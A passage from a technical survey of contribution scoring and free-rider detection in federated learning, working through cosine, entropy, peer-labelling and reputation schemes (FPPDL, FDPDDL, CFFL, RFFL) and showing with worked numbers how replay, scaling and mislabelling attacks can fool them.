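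Pan's team give a mathematical reason to use the cosine anyway. If v(S) is the cosine between a group's combined update and everyone's, then cos(uᵢ, u) approximates party i's Shapley value with a bounded error and requires only one comparison per party. The approximation doesn't help the specialist, because v is already higher for groups that agree with the majority. The team found that parties with diverse data could be slow to align with the others and would get too little credit, so they added a second score for diversity. For graphs, this score is the share of all known structural patterns that appear in a party's data.

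In the experiments by Chen's team, the cosine was a good substitute for accuracy when every party was honest. It worked less well after two parties flipped labels in data they had largely altered, probably because the combined update then pointed in a worse direction. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) identifies free-riders by multiplying the cosine by the difference in error between the local and global models, since either measure alone may be incomplete.

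### Measuring the spread of an update

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) proposes a measure that needs neither validation data nor agreement with the majority. It is based on the last layer of the network, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a score for each class. A party with images of many classes tends to change this layer in more independent directions than a party with images of only one or two.

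Let M be the last layer's update, written as a table with one row per class. The evaluator multiplies M by its transpose to get a square matrix, MMᵀ, and divides this by the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of the result, p₁, p₂ and so on, add up to 1 and give the share of the update's energy in each independent direction. The score is their von Neumann entropy:

S = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

With ten classes, an update whose energy is spread evenly over ten directions scores ln 10, or 2.30. An update with two equal directions scores 0.69, and one with a single direction scores 0. The calculation is quick because the matrix has only as many rows and columns as there are classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the server took about 0.2 seconds per round to score and combine the updates.

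The paper compares the scores with the accuracy of each party's standalone model. On CIFAR-10, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, depending on how the researchers divided the data. On one very uneven division of CIFAR-100, it was 0.68, compared with −0.07 for a cosine-based measure. The cosine measure did better on a set of skin images (0.88 versus 0.82) and on CIFAR-10 when the parties had the same classes but different amounts of data (0.92 versus 0.81). Entropy is weaker in the latter case because it measures the variety of an update more than the number of records used to produce it.

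A second version, SpectralFuse, therefore combines entropy with a class-by-class cosine. It gives more weight to whichever of the two ranks the parties more consistently from round to round, and raises that 0.81 to 0.95. According to the paper, the more consistent ranking can still be the less accurate of the two. Standalone accuracy is also an odd target for a measure of contribution because it doesn't account for what the other parties already have, so the duplicates A and B would both score well, however little the second added.

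To test detection, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 among five parties and made one a free-rider, which had only a little data and padded it with copies. They repeated the experiment until each party had been the free-rider, and converted the scores to robust z-scores, which measure distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation.

For example, suppose five parties have scores of 0.22, 0.21, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.12, leaving out a transformation that the paper applies first. The median is 0.22 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so the last party has a z-score of −10. An ordinary z-score would be about −2, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. In a group of five, a single outlier's ordinary z-score can never be much further from zero than that.

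The researchers counted detections separately in four stages of 50 rounds. Detection rates were high in the middle and late stages but lower in the first. In that first stage, both versions sometimes flagged an honest party, probably because the scores had not yet separated. The free-rider would therefore have received the model for many rounds before the system could reliably identify it.

This free-rider did train, though on very little data. The paper suggests catching parties that do no training by checking the size of their updates, but noise of the right size would pass that check. Independent random numbers in a wide last layer spread their energy almost evenly over all directions, so the formula should give them close to the maximum score. The cosine in SpectralFuse might correct this, but the experiments didn't include it.

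### How the averaging rule changes the scores

A party's score can change even when its data and behaviour stay the same. Pejo and colleagues trained five parties on CIFAR-10 with several ways of combining their updates, and scored them with GTG-Shapley and a cosine-based measure. The two measures often gave conflicting scores. Under ordinary averaging, the cosine-based measure gave a party with 51% of the data 0.556 of the credit, while GTG-Shapley gave it 0.187. A party with 6% of the data got 0.054 and 0.198. The team read this as a difference between quantity and quality. But the GTG-Shapley scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so they may not have distinguished the parties.

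A second experiment supports the less favourable interpretation. The first party's labels were all correct, the fifth's were all random, and the other three parties had a mix. GTG-Shapley gave the first party 0.203, the fifth 0.189, and the highest score, 0.218, to the fourth, where each label had a 75% chance of being replaced at random. The cosine-based scores fell steadily from 0.215 for the first party to 0.173 for the fifth, as they should. But when the server switched to Krum, a defence against sabotage that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, the party with random labels scored 0.212 and the party with correct labels scored 0.188.

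### Manipulating the scores

A free-rider can try to guess what the evaluator will reward. In *ACE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an attack that predicts the next global model from the last few. The attacker sends the predicted change as its own update, whereas a simpler replay attack only repeats the previous change. Predicting the change takes much less computing than honest training.

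The attack was tested on five measures of contribution, including a Shapley value, leave-one-out, CFFL's validation accuracy and RFFL's cosine. One party in ten launched the attack, always the one that would have scored lowest if honest. On CIFAR-10 with unequal amounts of data, the attacker's share of the credit under RFFL rose from 4.5% to 19.6%, moving it from last place to first. Under CFFL, on a set of photographs in 200 classes, it moved from last to second. The final model's accuracy stayed about the same.

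The attack works on different measures because they all reward an update that resembles a good global update. A cosine score does this directly. Tests on a validation set do it indirectly, because a correct prediction of the next model is itself an accurate model. None of these measures can distinguish a trained update from an extrapolated one.

A party can also raise its cosine score by enlarging its update, because a larger update pulls the average towards itself. If the specialist hospital in the two-parameter example multiplied its update by ten, its cosine would rise from 0.45 to 0.98. Xu's team proved that when the server uses a weighted average, an attacker that scales its update enough can score higher than any other party. Limiting the size of updates would restrict this, but would not stop a party from submitting an accurate prediction at normal size.

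The five existing defences tested each identified the attacker at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a party at random. Four of them flag updates that are far from the rest, but the attacker's update was unusually close to the average. The fifth flags parties whose updates are too similar to one another, which catches groups of copies but not a lone attacker.

*Breaking Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, studied free-rider attacks on contribution scores. According to a summary by Chen and Li (2026), a disguised update can pass basic checks and still earn about 15 to 20% of the credit under common measures, without necessarily making the model worse in the short term. How serious this is depends on the size of the group. An equal share is 20% among five parties but 10% among ten, so in a group of ten the free-rider would get more credit than the average party.

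Pejo's team assumed a more powerful attacker that can see the other parties' updates before sending its own and has access to the server's validation set. In their Self Improvement attack, the attacker fits its update to the validation data. On census records divided evenly among five parties, one round of the attack raised the attacker's GTG-Shapley score by 103% on average and its leave-one-out score by 214%. The leave-one-out percentage is larger partly because the original scores were so small.

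The attack also improved the global model by the agreed measure, and the team suggests that the attacker deserves the higher score. That seems right only if the validation set represents the real task well. A model fitted to the validation answers may do no better on new cases, and the attacker would then get credit for contributing very little.

Their other attack, Targeted Decrease, lowers a rival's score and needs only 1 to 3% of the validation set. It worked best on uneven data, where an update could hurt one party more than the others. On evenly divided census records, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In every case, the attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's. Repeating the attack over several rounds made the global model so much worse that a server could detect the attack just by monitoring the loss.

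## How parties rate each other without a server

FPPDL and FDPDDL have no server to score contributions, so the parties score one another. Each party keeps a private score, called local credibility, for every other party. Hospital A may give hospital B a score of 0.5 while hospital C gives it 0.2, and both can be right, since B's updates may help A and do nothing for C. A party requests more update values from those it rates highly. If most parties rate a party below an agreed threshold, the group removes it.

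Parties rate each other in two stages. Before joint training starts, both schemes give every party the same labelling test. During training, FPPDL repeats this test in every round, while FDPDDL tests the parties' updates instead.

### The labelling test

Each party first trains two networks on its own data, a standalone model and a generator. The generator learns to produce artificial examples that resemble the real ones, with some noise to protect privacy. The party then releases some of these examples without labels. The number it releases is its sharing level times its number of records, so a party with 600 images and a sharing level of 0.1 releases 60.

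The other parties label the 60 images with their standalone models and send the labels back. The party that made the images labels them too, then puts all the labels in a table with one row per image and one column per party. It treats the most common label in each row as the right answer. A party that agrees with the majority on 54 of the 60 images has a match rate of 0.9. The rater then divides each match rate by the total for all the parties it is rating:

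local credibility of j = match rate of j / sum of the match rates of all rated parties

The scores on each list add up to 1. The test assumes that a party without data can't train a decent model and so can't label well. The parties also don't have to exchange any real records.

### Guessing on ten classes and on two

The test works less well when a free-rider can match the majority more often by guessing. For example, in a group of four, an honest party might rate two other honest parties, which each match the majority 90% of the time, and a free-rider that returns random labels. With ten classes, the free-rider matches about 10% of the time, so its credibility is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.05. With two classes, it matches about half the time, so its credibility rises to 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.22.

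FDPDDL sets its threshold at 2/(3n) for n parties, which is 1/6 for four. FPPDL uses 2/(3(n − 1)), or 2/9. The scores below follow from the published formulas and are not experimental results:

| Task | Free-rider's score | Each honest party's score | FDPDDL threshold | FPPDL threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Two classes | 0.217 | 0.391 | 0.167 | 0.222 |

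The free-rider fails by a wide margin under both schemes when there are ten classes, but with two classes it passes in FDPDDL and misses FPPDL's threshold by only 0.005. This matters little for the published FPPDL experiments, which used handwritten digits and house numbers, with ten classes each. But Lyu and colleagues also tried FDPDDL on two tasks with two classes: predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and predicting whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

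A party that guesses labels at random would rarely be reported. In the four-party example, an FDPDDL rater reports a party only if it matches the majority on fewer than 36% of the samples. In the census experiments with equal amounts of data, each party had 370 records, so at a sharing level of 0.1 it would release 37 samples. A guesser would be reported only if it matched the majority on 13 or fewer of them, which happens about 5% of the time. The guesser's own vote also counts towards the majority, which helps it slightly whenever the honest parties disagree.

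Guessing is harder in larger groups because FDPDDL's threshold rises with group size. The threshold is half the average match rate with four parties and approaches two-thirds as the group grows. If honest parties match the majority 90% of the time, a guesser on a two-class task can expect to fall below the threshold once the group has nine members. If they match it 75% of the time or less, the guesser's expected match rate stays above the threshold in a group of any size.

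Honest match rates may well be that low on hard tasks. The honest parties' standalone models were only about 54% accurate on the hospital records, barely better than guessing. They may still have agreed with one another more often than that, because models trained on similar records can make the same mistakes.

### What a party knows and what it sends

FPPDL's encryption lets a party read only the sum of the updates it receives, so a rater cannot examine any one party's update. FPPDL therefore repeats the labelling test during training. In each round, every party releases a random selection of its artificial samples, and the others label them with their current models. Both schemes blend each new score with earlier ones.

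Repeating the test keeps the scores current as each party's model changes, but a party with a good model doesn't have to send good updates. A hospital with plenty of data could train a model for its own use, label every sample well and send the others noise. If there are four parties and all match the majority at the same rate, this hospital gets a third of the credibility on each other party's list, the same as an honest party.

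The later tests are also easier for a free-rider that passed the first one. By then its model includes updates from the other parties' training, which help it label their samples.

*Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* argues that a party that labels well but sends random updates is unlikely to end up with a reasonable model. It gives no reason, and the party would still receive everyone else's updates. As a possible remedy, it suggests that each party test the combined updates on a validation set, and that training stop if most parties find the updates don't help. This would limit the damage from a saboteur. But testing the combined updates can't identify who sent the bad one, and an idle free-rider wouldn't cause training to stop as long as the others' updates were good enough.

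### Taking one update out

FDPDDL relies on noise for privacy, so a party can read each update it receives and test it separately. In every round, party i adds its own update and the others' updates to its parameters. It then subtracts party j's update and measures how the accuracy changes on its validation set. Write acc for the accuracy with party j's update and accⱼ for the accuracy without it. The score is:

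x = acc / (acc + accⱼ)

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−15 × (x − 0.5)))

If the update makes no difference, the two accuracies are equal and x and f are both 0.5. A helpful update scores above 0.5 and a harmful one below it. Ordinary changes in accuracy barely move x from 0.5, so the factor of 15 spreads the scores out.

The test takes little computation because the party adds the updates together, so leaving one out requires a single subtraction and no retraining. With n parties, each rater needs only n accuracy tests per round. The test is also more local than the labelling test, since each rater checks the updates against its own records without relying on a majority label from all parties.

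Suppose party i rates three others, two of which are modest helpers with f = 0.52. This means that removing either one would lower accuracy by about 2%, for example from 90% to 88%. The table shows how the third party would score if party i judged it on this round alone, again calculated from the published formulas:

| Accuracy with its update | Accuracy without it | f | Share of credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
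| 90% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 88% | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Only the party in the last row falls below the threshold of 1/6. Parties that send an empty update, help a little, or do slight harm all score almost the same. A party falls below the threshold only if its f is less than 0.208, which means that removing its update would have to raise accuracy by about 43% in relative terms, or about 18% when there are many parties.

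Such a large rise is often impossible. If the model is 90% accurate with the update, removing it can raise accuracy to at most 100%, and the party would still get 0.28 of the credibility. With four parties, the threshold cannot be reached whenever accuracy with the update is above about 70%. The rule can therefore catch a party whose update severely damages the model, but almost never one that does nothing.

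Each party's validation set was small. In the digit experiments with equal amounts of data, each party had 600 images and reserved 20% of them, or 120, for validation. At 90% accuracy, the model gets 108 of these right, and without the update from a party that contributes modestly, it would get about 106. Only two images separate that party from a free-rider, and the noise that parties add for privacy could easily produce a difference that large. Towards the end of training, when every update is small, all the scores drift towards 0.5.

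A low score can also make a party harder to judge. Parties request fewer update values from those they rate poorly, and a smaller update usually has a smaller effect on accuracy. A bad party's score may therefore move closer to 0.5 because its raters use fewer of its update values.

However, treating a missing effect as a mild result protects honest parties that seem to add nothing only because another party has the same data or because the rater never sees the kind of data they specialise in.

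Leave-one-out may not be the best choice even for catching harm. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) compared it with two newer scores in a group with evenly distributed data, where one party had deliberately switched its labels. Both newer scores identified that party better than leave-one-out or a cosine measure, and almost as well as the Shapley value. However, a party that sends no useful information may be harder to find than one that switches its labels.

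### What the simulations found

Lyu and colleagues simulated free-riders that returned random labels in the first stage of FDPDDL and sent random or "carefully crafted" updates in the second. They report that the scheme detected and excluded free-riders in the first stage in most cases, and that none survived both stages.

The main text has no table of detection rates and omits the number of trials and the names of the datasets used in these simulations. The first result is what the formula predicts if the simulations used the ten-class tasks, but it would be surprising on a two-class task with four parties.

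The second result is harder to explain with the threshold alone. Parties in FDPDDL add updates together instead of averaging them, so random updates can do serious damage, and the test could plausibly catch those. An unchanged model or a well-made replay would do much less harm, and its score should stay close to 0.5. Free-riders can also run out of tokens, the credits that parties exchange for each other's update values, and the researchers expected this to force them out eventually. The simulations may therefore reflect the effect of the tokens as much as the ratings.

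The FPPDL experiments included a group of four honest parties and one free-rider. Setting the threshold too low let the free-rider in and made the results less fair. This test was for choosing the threshold and used only one kind of free-rider and ten-class data, so it doesn't provide a general detection rate.

It is hard to conclude much from either set of simulations, except that random labels are easy to spot when there are many classes. Labelling the samples by hand would have worked better than labelling them at random, but it was laborious in 2020. General-purpose AI models can now label simple pictures such as digits at almost no cost, so a party with no data could pass this part of the test without manual work.

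### Outvoted by the majority

The labelling test also puts honest parties with unusual data at risk, and both schemes allow this. A different experiment on FDPDDL shows how severe the problem can be.

In the privacy experiment, an attacker tried to reconstruct the other parties' private data by training a generator during the collaboration. This attack works only if the attacker's data come from different classes than the victims' data. The victims had images of the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had 5 to 9. According to Lyu and colleagues, FDPDDL could exclude the attacker, mostly in the first stage, because the attacker's labels rarely matched the majority's.

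But the attacker failed the labelling test because of its data, not its attack. A model trained only on the digits 5 to 9 can't label a 3 correctly, so an honest party with the same images would also match the majority on almost none of the victims' samples. A free-rider picking digits at random would match on about 10%, so the test would rank it above the honest party.

A party whose data partly overlap with the others' scores higher. In the four-party example, a hospital that matches the majority on half of the samples scores 0.217, the same as a free-rider who guesses on a two-class task. FDPDDL would keep both parties, while FPPDL would report them.

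The test can also go wrong when the specialist does the rating. Suppose it releases artificial scans of a rare disease and the three other hospitals, which have never seen the disease, all label them as pneumonia. The specialist is outvoted three to one, so under the test's rules it must give the others full marks for agreeing on the wrong diagnosis.

The theory behind the test, according to *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*, is that two parties can help each other only if their data differ but overlap to some degree. The scoring doesn't fit this theory well. Two parties with nearly identical data will tend to give the same labels, and if their data are also typical of the group, they will give each other high scores.

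Researchers in peer prediction study this kind of scoring, designing rewards for reports that nobody can check directly, such as opinions or local measurements. The simplest method, output agreement, rewards people when their answers match. According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), in the basic form of this method, a person who observes x and reports y can expect a reward equal to the probability, given x, that another person also reports y. Honesty therefore maximizes the expected reward only if people who observe x think others are more likely to have observed x than anything else. This condition is called "self-dominating".

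The rare-disease hospital doesn't meet the condition. Suppose its model identifies the disease on a scan, but the hospital expects only a 15% chance that the majority will agree and an 80% chance that it will say pneumonia. The hospital can then protect its credibility by returning a label it believes is wrong. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the general problem that output agreement encourages people to over-report the majority's answer.

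Agreement also doesn't prove that anyone knows the answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that people can agree in advance to give the same answer every time and all collect the full reward. In a labelling test, parties that labelled every image as a 7 would match each other perfectly.

### How much the bias costs

Apart from the privacy attack, both founding papers tested only parties whose data came from the same distribution, so they never measured what happens to an honest specialist. The closest evidence comes from methods that use a server. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* includes tests in which one or more of five parties held classes that were rare or missing elsewhere. The researchers compared several ways of weighting the parties' models, including one based on the cosine between each update and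 the average:

| Weighting | Accuracy on rare classes, FashionMNIST (clothing) | Accuracy on rare classes, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82% | 40% |
| Validation accuracy (CFFL) | 83% | 45% |
| Cosine with the average | 0% | 0% |
| Class-by-class evidence (CELM) | 91% | 61% |

The cosine measure was also poor at detecting free-riders when a specialist was present. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.96 when the group included a free-rider but no specialist. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a free-rider as more suspicious than an honest party, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding a specialist lowered the AUROC to 0.08, meaning the measure ranked the free-rider as less suspicious than an honest party in about 92% of comparisons.

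These free-riders held a little data from common classes and sent real updates, so the result is weak evidence about free-riders who send random labels or noise. The experiment also used the cosine measure rather than the labelling test, though both reward agreement with the majority. It still shows that a score of this kind can go from nearly perfect to worse than having no score when one unusual party joins.

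In CELM, the method in the last row, the server tests each party's model on each class instead of comparing parties with the average. It starts with a random image and adjusts it to maximize the model's score for that class. A model that has learned the class well should produce a high score. The server subtracts a baseline, divides each party's result by the total for all parties, and averages these shares over the classes.

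Suppose there are ten classes. Three ordinary hospitals have equally good evidence for nine of them, and only the specialist has any for the tenth. The specialist gets the whole share for that class, or 0.1 overall, and the others get 0.3 each. A party whose model shows no evidence for any class gets 0. In the tests, CELM's AUROC was 1.00 on both datasets, with or without the specialist. CELM assumes that nobody is trying to corrupt the training and that the server can examine each party's whole model. Parties in FDPDDL send each other only selected update values, so CELM would need some changes to work there.

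Measures that don't compare parties with the majority can also be unfair to specialists. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and Hong, 2021) showed in theory and in simulations that the Shapley value underestimates parties that alone hold some kind of data. In decentralised learning with uneven data, *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* tested six defences against malicious parties on three image datasets. All six made the results less fair between groups than ordinary weighted averaging, even when nobody attacked.

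Separate scores would let each hospital decide for itself whether the specialist is a worthwhile partner. A ban by majority vote removes that choice, even for a hospital that wants the specialist's updates.

### Rating peers on one's own labels

Later schemes have moved away from the majority vote. In *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), each party judges its peers using its own labelled data. The parties exchange predictions on each other's encrypted examples, and each trains its model both to fit its own labels and to match its peers' predictions.

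To rate a peer, a party calculates two gradients. One is the direction that would make its model fit its own labels better, and the other is the direction that would make it imitate the peer. The party then compares the two:

s = (1 − cos) / 2

If both gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and s is 0, so imitating the peer moves the model in the same direction as training on the true labels. If they point in opposite directions, s is 1. Another function converts s into a reputation, which the party updates over time. Random predictions should move the model in a direction mostly unrelated to the labels, so a guesser shouldn't be able to score well just by agreeing with other guessers.

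A specialist also no longer has to agree with the majority. A hospital that has treated even a few patients with the rare disease can find out that the specialist's predictions for them are right. A hospital with no such patients can't tell, so it may rate the specialist too low for its own future needs, but that rating doesn't have to affect anyone else. The scheme is designed for fewer than ten parties, partly because working with encrypted data is demanding.

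*Test-time Collective Prediction* (2021) has each party rate its peers separately for each new case instead of giving each peer a single score. The party measures how accurate the others' models are on the most similar of its own labelled records. It can then trust a specialist's model on a rare disease but ignore it on broken bones. The parties share their predictions and revise them repeatedly, giving more weight to the peers they trust, until they reach a joint answer. The method combines finished models and doesn't decide whose updates to use in training.

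Other methods also compare predictions on shared examples, but get the examples from a different source. In *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (2023), all parties have the same unlabelled dataset and work towards agreement on its labels, with a proof that the method limits the influence of low-quality participants. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (2024) uses a public reference dataset to check both how good a peer's model is and how similar it is to the rater's own. With a common dataset, no party has to train a generator, but someone has to choose the data. If it contains no cases of the rare disease, the ratings can't reflect the specialist's knowledge of it.

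### Credit for indirect help

In FPPDL and FDPDDL, every party can exchange updates with every other party. In a larger network, a party may receive updates only from its neighbours, but it can still benefit indirectly from other parties. In a chain A–B–C, for instance, what A learns reaches C through B, although C never receives anything directly from A.

*TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) has each party send its neighbours two versions of its model, from before and after the round's training. Each neighbour swaps one for the other and measures the change in accuracy on a test set that all parties share. From these changes, it calculates each sender's Shapley value, or a leave-one-out score to save time. With four neighbours, the Shapley value takes 36 accuracy tests per round and leave-one-out takes 9. With ten neighbours, they take 2,058 and 21.

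A party that returns an unchanged model gets zero for that round, since the two versions are the same. In FDPDDL it would get 0.5 before the rater rescales the scores.

The credit then spreads through the network the same way the models do. Suppose B finds that A's training added 3 points of accuracy to B's model. In the next round, C averages its model equally with B's, so it also takes on half of B's record of credit, and A gets 1.5 points for its contribution to C. A coordinator that never sees the models tracks the credit.

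Anada's team compared the resulting rankings with Shapley values calculated by rerunning the training for every possible subset of the eight parties. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was between 0.52 and 0.95, depending on how the parties' data differed. On FashionMNIST, it was zero when some parties had wrong labels. It was only 0.10 when the parties had equal amounts of similar data, but they then contributed nearly equally, so small errors could easily change the order. With 25 parties, the correlations were mostly weak.

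A free-rider can cheat by sending a deliberately bad "before" model, which makes its training look more useful than it was. To counter this, the neighbour replaces any "before" model that is less accurate than its own. Raters can also lie about the scores they calculate, so the coordinator looks for reports that don't fit the rest and replaces them with its own estimate.

In tests with 25 parties, of which 3, 5 or 7 were inflating each other's scores, the coordinator found all the false reports but also flagged an average of 6 or 7 honest ones per round. The method assumes that honest raters report roughly the same value for a given party. This is more reasonable with a shared test set than with private ones, but how much a party helps its neighbour can still depend on what the neighbour's model has already learned. The coordinator may therefore flag a truthful report of an unusually large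 benefit from a specialist party.

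## Reputation: scores that remember

A reputation is a contribution score that carries over from one round to the next. The simplest kind is a moving average, which blends each new measurement with the old score:

new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × this round's measurement

The weight on the past, α, is 0.2 in FPPDL, 0.5 in CFFL and 0.95 in RFFL. A higher weight makes a party's score less sensitive to an unlucky round, but slower to fall when the party stops contributing.

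Suppose an honest party's measurements average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scheme expels anyone whose score falls below 0.3. The chance of a measurement that low is only about 2% in any one round, but over 100 rounds a scheme without memory would expel the party nine times out of ten. The table shows what different weights do, if the errors are normally distributed and independent from round to round:

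| Weight on the past | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of expelling the honest party within 100 rounds | Rounds until a party that stops contributing falls below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | About 90% | 1 |
| 0.2 (FPPDL) | 0.082 | About 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 (CFFL) | 0.058 | Under 3% | 1 |
| 0.95 (RFFL) | 0.016 | Almost none | 10 |

With these numbers, a weight of 0.5 gives nearly all the protection and still responds immediately when a party stops contributing. At 0.95, that party can keep collecting updates for ten rounds.

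Averaging removes only random error. The hospital with the rare disease may score low in every round because its updates don't help the others, and its moving average will then be low too.

### How CFFL calculates a reputation

In CFFL, a server holds a validation set and a list of reputations. For the experiments in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, the validation set was 10% of the training examples. A round goes like this:

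1. Each party trains on its own data and limits every value in its update to between −0.01 and 0.01. It then sends either the whole update or only the largest values, for example the top 10%.
2. The server adds each update to a model and measures that model's accuracy on the validation set.
3. It divides each party's accuracy by the total for all parties, which gives x.
4. It calculates the party's score for the round as sinh(5x), where sinh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y)) / 2.
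5. It averages this score with the party's old reputation, rescales the results to add up to 1, and removes any party below the threshold.

The sinh function curves upwards, so it widens the gap between good and bad scores. The researchers call it a punishment function and the 5 a punishment factor, but the punishment is mild. If four parties have an accuracy of 90% and a fifth has 45%, each of the four gets a score 2.3 times the fifth's. In a group of 20 with one party at 45% and the rest at 90%, the ratio is 2.02, barely above the ratio of 2 between the accuracies themselves, because sinh is almost a straight line for small inputs.

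CFFL gives old reputations and new scores equal weight, but the new scores have more influence because they are larger. The old reputations add up to 1. With ten equally good parties, each new score is sinh(0.5), or about 0.52, for a total of 5.2. After rescaling, the old reputations account for only about 16% of the result. Past reputation therefore fades slightly faster in CFFL than in FPPDL, unless the software rescales the new scores before blending them, a step the published algorithm doesn't include.

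The threshold is 1/(3n) for n remaining parties when they hold different amounts of data, and 1/(6n) when they hold different numbers of classes. The researchers found both values by trial and error, and warned that a low threshold lets in weak contributors while a high one isolates too many parties.

The looser rule probably exists for parties like the one in their experiment that had images of only one digit. A model that recognizes only one digit gets about 10% of a balanced validation set right, the same as a model that has learned nothing. If the server tests each party's own model, no threshold can keep the single-digit party and remove one whose model has learned nothing.

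### When an empty update passes

In step 2, the server tests a different model depending on how much the parties upload, and the model it tests determines whether CFFL can detect a party that sends an update of zeros.

When parties upload whole updates, the server keeps a copy of each party's model. All the copies start from the same random parameters, and the server adds to each copy only the updates that its owner sends. A free-rider's copy therefore never improves. Suppose there are four honest parties and one free-rider. The honest parties' copies are 85% accurate on handwritten digits, and the free-rider's copy is still at 10%. The free-rider's reputation drops from 0.2 to 0.047 in one round, which is below the threshold of 0.067, so the server removes the free-rider.

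When parties upload only part of each update, the server can't rebuild their models, so it adds each partial update to a shared model and scores the resulting accuracy. A free-rider's empty update leaves the shared model unchanged, so its score is the shared model's accuracy. If the shared model is 85% accurate and each honest update raises it to 86%, the free-rider's reputation settles at 0.198 and each honest party's at 0.201. The free-rider would be at risk only if its update lowered the shared model's accuracy below about 30%.

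Whole uploads don't always expose the free-rider either. On a task with two equally common classes, an untrained model is right half the time. If the honest copies are 80% accurate, the free-rider's reputation settles at 0.12, well above the threshold. One of CFFL's two test datasets, a balanced selection of the census records, had two equally common classes. A free-rider could also resend the updates it downloaded in the previous round, so that its copy improves along with everyone else's.

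The researchers tested free-riding with one party that always uploaded random values. They report that CFFL always identified and isolated it early, without any effect on accuracy or convergence, but they published no figures for these runs. This was probably an easy test, because random values ruin the free-rider's own copy when parties upload everything and can damage the shared model when they upload only part. An empty update would have been a better test of partial uploads.

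### How RFFL calculates a reputation

RFFL needs no validation set. The server first rescales all updates to the same length, so a party gains nothing by enlarging its own. It then multiplies each update by its sender's current reputation and adds the results into a combined update. Each round, the server computes the cosine between each party's update and the combined update, and averages it into that party's reputation, with a weight of 0.95 on the old reputation. Any party whose reputation falls below 1/(3N), where N is the number of parties, is permanently removed.

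*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* explains the threshold as a requirement to contribute at least a third of an equal share. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest parties and two free-riders, who sent random values between −1 and 1, the server removed both free-riders within five rounds.

That is surprisingly fast for a weight of 0.95, and rescaling explains it. Assume that each honest update has a cosine of 0.6 with the combined update and each free-rider's has a cosine of 0. Everyone starts with a share of 1/12. Before rescaling, the reputations add up to

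0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0) = 1.25

A free-rider keeps 0.95 of its old score, and the server then divides this by 1.25, so each round multiplies its share by 0.95 / 1.25 = 0.76. After four rounds it has 33.4% of its starting share, just above the one-third limit. After the fifth it has 25.4% and is removed. In practice the cosine would be a little above 0, because the free-rider's own update is part of the combined one, and this might delay the removal by about a round.

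The past therefore counts for 76% here, not the nominal 95%. It counts for less in larger groups because there are more new cosines to add. With 100 honest parties and the same cosine of 0.6, it would count for only 24%. The nominal weights of the three schemes are thus a poor guide to how long past scores affect reputation in each one.

In the same test, the honest parties' models were less accurate under RFFL (91 to 94%) than under ordinary averaging (97%), even though RFFL removed the free-riders. Random values tend to cancel out in an average, whereas RFFL also limits what lower-ranked parties can download. RFFL did keep the free-riders from getting the model, which ordinary averaging would have given them.

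### The same free-rider with a replay

Suppose the two free-riders replay the last round's combined update instead of sending random values, and this gives them a cosine of 0.6 too. Every party's score before rescaling is then 0.95/12 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.109. The twelve scores add up to 1.31, and dividing by that returns every share to 1/12. The free-riders can continue like this until training ends.

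The free-riders can be safe with lower cosines than the honest parties. If the cosines stay constant, each party's share approaches its own cosine divided by the sum of all the cosines, so a party is then safe as long as its cosine is at least a third of the group's average. In this example, the two free-riders need cosines of only about 0.18 each. The weight on the past affects only how quickly the shares approach their final values.

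The RFFL experiments didn't include replays. According to Nakamura, the 2022 detector study by Chen and colleagues found RFFL ineffective against them, as the formula predicts. An attack by Wang's team had a worse effect, causing RFFL to remove most of the honest parties in a test on digits.

### When the server removed the honest parties

RFFL can also fail in this way against saboteurs. The researchers added parties that labelled every handwritten 1 as a 7 and otherwise trained properly. With 10 honest parties and 11 saboteurs, the honest parties lost reputation until the server removed them.

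The published accuracy figures don't show this. The best honest party reached 93.5% and classified no 1s as 7s, while the model trained with ordinary averaging misread 48.6% of the 1s. RFFL looks robust by comparison only because it had thrown out the honest parties, which were safe because they were training alone.

The scheme has a feedback loop that makes this more likely. Reputations set the weight of each update in the combined update, which then determines the next reputations. If one group of similar updates gets slightly ahead, the combined update moves towards it, the cosines of its members rise, and those members get more weight in the next round.

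Saboteurs may not need a majority. In further runs, five honest parties trained with two, five or ten saboteurs, with the data divided in two different ways. The researchers report that almost all of these runs ended with only saboteurs in the system. Since a third of the runs had just two saboteurs, at least one of those probably ended this way. The researchers suggest that mislabelling one digit in ten leaves an update much like that of an honest party with little or poor data. The saboteurs' data may also have helped them, since each had 600 examples drawn evenly from all the digits.

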